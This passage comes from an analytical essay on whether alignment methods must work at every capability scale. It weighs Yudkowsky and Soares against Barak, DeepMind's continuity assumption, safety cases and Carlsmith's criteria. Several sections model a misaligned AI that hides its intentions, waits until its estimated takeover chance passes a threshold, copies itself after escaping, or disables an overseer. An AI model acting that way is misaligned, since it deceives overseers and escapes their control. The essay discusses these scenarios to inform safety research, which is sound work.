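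3. If an AI above that level is misaligned, nobody gets to correct the mistake.
4. Developers' methods therefore have to work the first time, in a situation where nobody has tested them.

To support premise 2, Yudkowsky and Soares ask how people could find out whether a man called Bob would make a safe dictator. Good conduct in charge of a town wouldn't show what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still throw him out. Developers might trick a weak AI into believing that it could take over, but this would only test an AI that can be fooled.

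Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many areas but fails near the speed of light. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because Newton's errors grow smoothly with speed. An object's true momentum exceeds the value from his formula by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 15% at half and 129% at nine tenths. Engineers who sent out faster and faster probes would discover the problem long before the highest speeds, unless they skipped the speeds in between or the probes sent back false readings.

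Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agreed that developers must succeed on that try. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the stronger claim that developers can't learn anything from earlier experiments and failures.

### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, takes a similar position in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the discussion below it. In the book's story, an AI called Sable develops its own goals while working on hard maths problems. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after 16 more hours on 200,000 chips, which he regards as a small addition to the earlier training. He accepts that a completely new and larger training run could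 turn out worse, but expects developers who keep measuring to notice. They can therefore learn about future models by studying which methods scale. The programmers' company is planning a new run. On Barak's view, it should be able to see if its methods fail, but it can't be sure they will keep working.

Barak replaces Bob the mock dictator with a long series of Bobs. Early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually one might run a town and another a province. The last Bob's betrayal would be a surprise only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds this very unlikely. If alignment fails, he expects increasingly large failures well before one that could kill everyone. People might still explain those failures away, but they would have had many chances to act on them.

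The break-ins Anthropic reported in 2026 are the kind of middle-sized failure Barak predicted. They are weaker evidence about a model that is deliberately waiting, since such a model would try to avoid incidents like these.

Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the need to generalise from a situation where people can learn from failure to one where failure kills them. Another commenter answered that the differences between two situations may not matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The dispute is therefore about whether a real chance to take over would change what a model does.

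Others doubted that early failures would lead to a proper fix. A coauthor of the study that trained o3 not to take covert actions expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero and look like progress, because companies have reasons to train against visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. Another commenter objected that current methods make failures rarer but don't limit how bad the worst one can be.

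### Three kinds of smoothness

Barak and his critics can agree that models' abilities will improve smoothly. They disagree about what this implies for the chance that an attempt to take over would succeed (*opportunity*) and for how often and how badly models misbehave (*behaviour*).

A small gain in a model's ability can greatly increase its opportunities. One commenter points out that a quantity shrinks toward zero if it is repeatedly multiplied by slightly less than one, but grows without limit if the multiplier is slightly more than one. If each escaped copy of a model makes an average of 0.9 further copies before somebody shuts it down, one escape leads on average to about ten copies in total. If each makes an average of 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone will contain about 117 copies on average.

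An AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its opportunity to take over grows slowly. In another commenter's model, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI acts once it believes its chance has reached a threshold, say 23%. This rule would be sensible if a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing and it valued waiting 23% as much as winning. For the first 22 days, the AI behaves well in every test. If the developers trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The developers will probably contain it and can then study it. But the commenter did not know how they could stop it from acting when its chances were better.

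Barak objected that this model treats AI as a single entity whose only goal is to take over. In reality there would be many copies, from several companies, and developers might catch some of them. Suppose 1,000 copies estimate their chances of success with independent errors that have a standard deviation of five points. The most overconfident copy will overestimate its chance by about 16 points and act around day 7, when its real chance is only 7%. That would give developers a much earlier and safer warning. However, copies of one AI model share all their parameters, so they will probably make similar errors, which would give developers much less warning.

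Another commenter described a case where the useful warnings stop too early. Suppose models can reliably hide their intentions once they reach capability level 50, but can't take over until level 80. Developers can study only the schemers below level 50, which are bad at hiding. The developers' methods then have to keep working for 30 more levels without a reliable test.

The main arguments therefore rest on different assumptions:

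| Argument | Capability | Opportunity to take over | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's sharp left turn | Spreads quickly to new fields | Rises with capability | Breaks as capability spreads |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | May grow smoothly | Eventually becomes real | May change once the opportunity is real |
| Barak's reply | Grows smoothly | Small chances to do harm come before large ones | Gets worse in ways that developers can see |

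Evidence that capability grows smoothly counts against Soares's 2022 argument but not against the book's. It also gives Barak some indirect support, because it suggests that models that are bad at deception will come before models that are good at it. Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity assumptions*, expects these intermediate systems to give developers more than one try at alignment, though he adds that continuity does not imply safety. Developers also have to catch these models and learn lessons from them that still hold once models are better at hiding.

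### Looking for the break in a laboratory

In an early comment to Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the mission-critical stage. Christiano later suggested an experiment that might test part of it. An overseer corrects a model whenever it tries to cheat for reward, and researchers then make the model capable enough to disable the overseer. The break in behaviour is sudden if the model behaves well for a while and then disables the overseer, with no failed attempts in between.

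This partly answers premise 2, because nobody has to deceive the model. It really can defeat this overseer, much as Bob might run a town whose people can't remove him. The stakes are still far smaller than in a real takeover, and that difference might affect how a model behaves.

Christiano proposed the experiment in 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic partly because people are bad at predicting *phase shifts*, changes in how a system works and not just in how well it works. For example, a model might start keeping notes on the internet, and tools that only examine its weights would miss the information in those notes. Christiano asked why such a shift should happen around the time models become able to cause a catastrophe. If models often change how they store information, researchers can study the changes in harmless models. Alfour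 answered that the change could come at a different time and still be too late for people to study properly.

Christiano thought that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory. He put the chance that they could study deceptive models there, if such models arise at all, at over 50%. He recommended methods that have no particular reason to break just when failures become catastrophic. Ordinary human ratings don't meet this condition, because a model that can fool its raters is both harder to train and more dangerous. Christiano doubted that companies and governments would manage a delay of more than a year or two, even after a convincing demonstration of such failures.

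### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is based partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort.

This assumption lets developers test their methods and discover mistakes as capabilities grow. It also means the methods don't have to work for arbitrarily capable AI, only for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next several scales. In effect, Shah and colleagues replace "every scale" with a limit that moves upwards, which requires finding each new procedure before the old one fails.

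The plan can tolerate some sudden jumps in ability, as long as they are rare, each affects only a narrow skill, and none takes a model from completely unable to reliably able to do a task. For example, a sudden improvement at finding software flaws is less dangerous if the model still can't plan a long operation.

Shah and colleagues have fairly good evidence for the assumption. One study they cite predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points for a tenfold increase in computing power. Another used a twentieth of the larger model's computing power to predict its average error across 17 tasks to within one point. Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which models went from chance to over 90% in one step, and the two they describe involved roughly tenfold or larger increases in computing power. The programmers' company plans a tenfold step from its medium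 model to its large one. Unless it also trains some models in between, even a smooth change could look like a jump.

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if it gets every step right. As its success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, its score rises from 1% to 12% to 82%. Counting correct steps would show a much smoother improvement. But as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A takeover that needs every step to succeed would also become likely quite quickly as the success rate per step rose.

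All of this evidence concerns capability. Testing reveals a flaw in an alignment method only if the flaw affects behaviour in the tests, and it may not do so even when capability improves smoothly. Shah and colleagues therefore add a second line of defence, which uses monitoring and limits on access to prevent severe harm even if the model is misaligned.

The assumption also doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow in calendar time. Barak gives an example in which the first model takes eight months to train, and each model trains a better successor in half the time. The series would take less than 16 months, and the tenth model would take about 11 hours. Barak expects hardware to prevent anything this fast. Shah and colleagues take rapid acceleration seriously enough to plan for AI to do more of the safety work.

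In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that because progress is continuous, there will be no pause between the arrival of expert AI scientists and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes work. A company that meets the standard in stages would therefore have to complete each stage while its customers were already relying on the models.

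## Whether the standard asks too much

Christiano's standard requires one procedure that works at every scale and under every plausible account of how learning works. This is much harder than replacing alignment methods along the way, which only requires a company to find each new method in time. Christiano defended the standard in 2017 with arguments about human judgement, the speed of research and the competition for resources.

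### Christiano's reasons

People are bad at judging when a limited method will stop working. Nobody knows much about future systems, so it is easy to assume that a method with known limits will probably be fine. A researcher who has to argue that the method works at any scale is less likely to make this mistake. Christiano made the same point about efficiency. People can tell whether a method is roughly as efficient as its rivals, but if it is less efficient, they can't tell how large the gap will turn out to be. He also thought a method that works in every situation people can foresee is more likely to work in unforeseen ones.

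One answer is to leave a safety margin, as bridge engineers do. A company that expects its method to work up to some level of capability could stop well short of that level. But a margin helps only if the company knows roughly how wrong its estimate could be, and capability has no natural unit for measuring the margin.

Christiano also thought AI might automate much of AI research. Capability could then rise faster than people can replace the methods that stop working.

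A method that needs constant renewal competes with capability research for people and computing power. Christiano would accept this if the renewal took little work compared with capability research, but he thought people would underestimate the work. Competition between companies makes the problem worse because, if safety takes substantial resources, whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems.

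### How much of the research AI now does

In 2017 automated AI research was mostly hypothetical. Anthropic now publishes regular estimates of it, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means the AI did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

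For these figures, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The estimate therefore depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution.

The share of the work AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But if AI made 90% of the work go 2.25 times as fast, research would go twice as fast.

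METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at speed more directly, using internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that the main cause was help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress may also have sped up less on tasks that are hard to define and grade.

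Suppose an alignment method covers a range of capability that used to take two years to cross, and a replacement takes 18 months to develop, so the company has six months to spare. If capability research doubles in speed and alignment research doesn't, the old method fails six months before the new one is ready. If both double, the company still has three months to spare. Christiano's worry about speed therefore depends on which kind of research AI helps more. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while alignment research includes much work that is hard to specify, such as deciding which questions are worth studying. That gives his worry more support than it had in 2017, though nobody has measured the two speeds side by side.

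There is less evidence about the competition for resources. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Safety research also usually needs less computing power than training large models, so the figures don't measure total effort. A single week of data also can't show whether safety work is keeping up.

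### Objections to so high a bar

*Perhaps no procedure can meet the standard.* Christiano thought this quite possible, since he put the chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story at only 25–50%. He replied that it is very hard to say in advance what is impossible, and that researchers might only have to weaken the standard slightly. If there is a fundamental obstacle, people who understand it can choose better among less ambitious methods and build institutions to cope with their limitations. For instance, governments might be more willing to limit AI development if researchers had shown that no method is safe beyond a certain point. But researchers might fail for ten years and still not know whether the problem was impossible or just hard.

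*The standard may reject methods that would work in the actual world.* A method can have a convincing failure story that never comes true. Christiano himself guessed that doing nothing special would be enough for the progress that actually occurs. Whether it is a mistake to reject such a method depends on the stakes. If the method brings a benefit B when it works and a loss L when it fails, using it is worthwhile on average only if its chance of failure is below

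B / (B + L).

If the loss is nine times the benefit, the highest acceptable chance of failure is 10%. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, it is 0.1%, so a failure story with a 1% chance of coming true is enough to reject the method. The calculation assumes that rejecting the method avoids the loss. If a less careful company will go ahead anyway, a cautious company may avoid little of the loss by refusing.

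*Work on the standard diverts effort from the next few models.* In 2025, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggested research that people could do now and developers would find useful later. Many of the suggestions were for better tests, monitors and ways to understand a model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers thought existing measures of alignment were fairly superficial, good enough for the chatbots of the time but not for future systems in high-stakes settings. Better measures would help with the next model even if they didn't work at every scale.

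A method that works at every scale would help with the next model too, but only if researchers finish it in time. Faster AI development strengthens both sides of this argument, because it leaves less time to complete an ambitious method or to replace a limited one. The objection would be strong if the whole field worked to Christiano's standard, but it is much weaker if only a few groups do while others work on the next models.

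*Nobody needs safety at unlimited capability.* Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't try to work out now how to build the most powerful AI possible. A defender of the standard can answer that "every scale" doesn't have to include unlimited capability, since Christiano began with foreseeable kinds of progress.

A better reply is that developers may not be able to choose where progress stops. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is least certain alignment can be solved in that scenario, and that it warns rare misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand. A company that needs safety only up to one level of capability might reach a much higher one before it could react.

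A general claim can also be easier to establish than a limited one. Proving that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² takes only a few lines, while checking the first trillion cases one by one would take a very long time. Alignment might not work this way, though. For example, a method that relies on people reading the model's work is far easier to justify for weak models than for strong ones.

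### Four weaker standards

Developers can relax the standard in several ways:

| Standard | What it provides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned up to a stated level | One procedure that works below a limit | Any assurance above the limit |
| Aligned under likely assumptions | Good behaviour if learning works as people expect | Protection if those expectations are wrong |
| A safety case for each model | An argument about one model in one use, for a limited time | Any assurance about the next model |
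| Carlsmith's account of success | Safe use of some superintelligent AI | Any assurance that people can safely go further |

A guarantee that holds only up to a stated level needs a rule for what happens when models reach that level. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which AI companies would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. This commitment to wait would replace a guarantee at higher levels. That is reasonable if companies do wait, but models can reach a limit quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. A guarantee that covered only models that fail most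 of CORE-Bench would have stopped applying to the leading systems in little more than a year.

A developer who relies on likely assumptions has to decide how likely they are. Suppose a company accepts a procedure if the combined probability of its failure stories is below 5%. Standard training methods would fail this test under Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming, but scheming would add little to the total under Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% or less. A strict developer doesn't need these probabilities, but still has to decide which stories are plausible.

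### A safety case for each model

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose that a developer argue for the safety of one deployment at a time. The developer describes the AI systems, the setting they will operate in and for how long, and argues that the chance of a catastrophe in that period is below a threshold such as 0.1%. Extending the period requires a new assessment. Auditors keep checking the argument, and regulators withdraw approval if it no longer holds. Clymer and colleagues also want outside experts to write a "risk case" against the system, because reviewers may not notice what a developer's argument leaves out.

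They distinguish four kinds of argument, which they expect developers to rely on in roughly this order as AI becomes more capable:

- Inability: the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: the AI couldn't cause one with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the AI is safe.

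The programmers' company could probably use an inability argument for its small model, which only completes single functions. It might need a trustworthiness argument for the large model, and would then have to show that the model isn't just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably take fundamental research advances. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability, and none got full marks on all three. Making a separate safety case for each model therefore lets a company postpone much of the alignment problem, but not avoid it. If staff at leading companies are right that their strongest internal models are hard to contain, arguments from inability and control may already be getting weaker.

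Anthropic's risk reports partly follow this approach. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic relied on a survey about the use of its models that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

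Anthropic wrote another risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside review is useful here because METR disagreed with Anthropic on points that matter. But it is also slow, since METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covers, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

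Risks can also add up across safety cases. If ten companies each release 20 models, and every release carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%.

### Carlsmith's account of success

Carlsmith defines solving the alignment problem by what people can do with AI. Developers succeed if they build superintelligent AI agents, avoid losing control, and can safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. Losing control means that AI systems seek power nobody intended them to have and become the dominant actors on the planet. "Superintelligent" means far better than any human expert at almost every kind of thinking, but not necessarily as capable as an AI could be.

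Carlsmith's account doesn't require methods that scale indefinitely. He would ask the first safe superintelligent systems how to go further. If they tried their hardest and couldn't find a safe way, he argues, people wouldn't have found one either. He also requires less competitiveness than Christiano does. Safe methods only have to be competitive enough, given the actual competition, that nobody loses control before the problem is solved. Most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control, and they can share safety methods with one another.

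Carlsmith's account gives up quite a lot in return. One developer could solve the problem in his sense and still be too late, because another developer's AI had already escaped. A developer could also succeed by luck, because the account requires the AI to be safe but doesn't require anyone to have good reason to believe it is. Carlsmith calls going ahead without such reasons a "cross-your-fingers" strategy, and finds it scary.

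Carlsmith also cannot leave out later models entirely, because he assumes that at least some of the superintelligent agents would choose to help people make the next generation safe or discover that they should stop. A developer therefore has to know something about how these agents will treat their successors, which is the difficult part of the step-by-step argument.

### A definition, a research target or a condition for deployment

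People can use Christiano's standard to define the word "aligned", to choose what to research, or to decide which models a company may deploy. The objections are stronger against some of these uses than others.

A definition can be useful even if nothing meets it, as with the perfect circle, which nobody can draw. But the complaint that the strict definition rejects methods that work is serious. Suppose the programmers' recipe would produce honest models at every scale, but researchers can't yet rule out an account of learning under which it would fail. By the strict definition, the recipe isn't aligned. If an experiment refutes that account a year later, the recipe becomes aligned without any change to its code. It would be more natural to say that the recipe was aligned all along and that researchers have now found out.

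The worst-case assumption therefore fits better as a test of what developers know than as part of the definition of "aligned". Competitiveness is also better left out of the definition. The imitation driver never tries to harm anyone, so it seems odd to call its training misaligned just because other cars can brake sooner. A clearer definition would call a procedure aligned if its models behave well at every scale it is meant to cover, and would treat worst-case assurance and competitiveness as separate questions.

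These oddities matter much less if the standard is a research target. Christiano presented it mainly as a way to choose among research directions, and a researcher who rejects a workable method doesn't stop anyone else from developing it. The objection that the standard diverts effort applies most directly to this use, since a definition alone doesn't take up researchers' time. Even so, the standard seems a good target for part of the field. Companies that now rely on their models' inability to do serious harm will eventually need arguments that their models are trustworthy, and those arguments depend on unfinished research.

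The standard is too strict as a general condition for deployment. The programmers' company couldn't sell even its small model until it had shown that the same training procedure would be safe at scales it may never reach. If no procedure can meet the standard, the condition would ban every model permanently, including harmless ones. A safety case for the particular model is a more sensible requirement, provided somebody checks it before the company moves on to the next model.

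That proviso fails if a company lets its AI systems build their own successors without people checking each generation. Nobody would know in advance how capable the later models will be, so a safety case for the first model would not be enough to justify starting the process. The company would need good reason to believe that the whole process stays safe at whatever scale it reaches, which is close to Christiano's original standard. Kaplan holds that, given current uncertainty about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.
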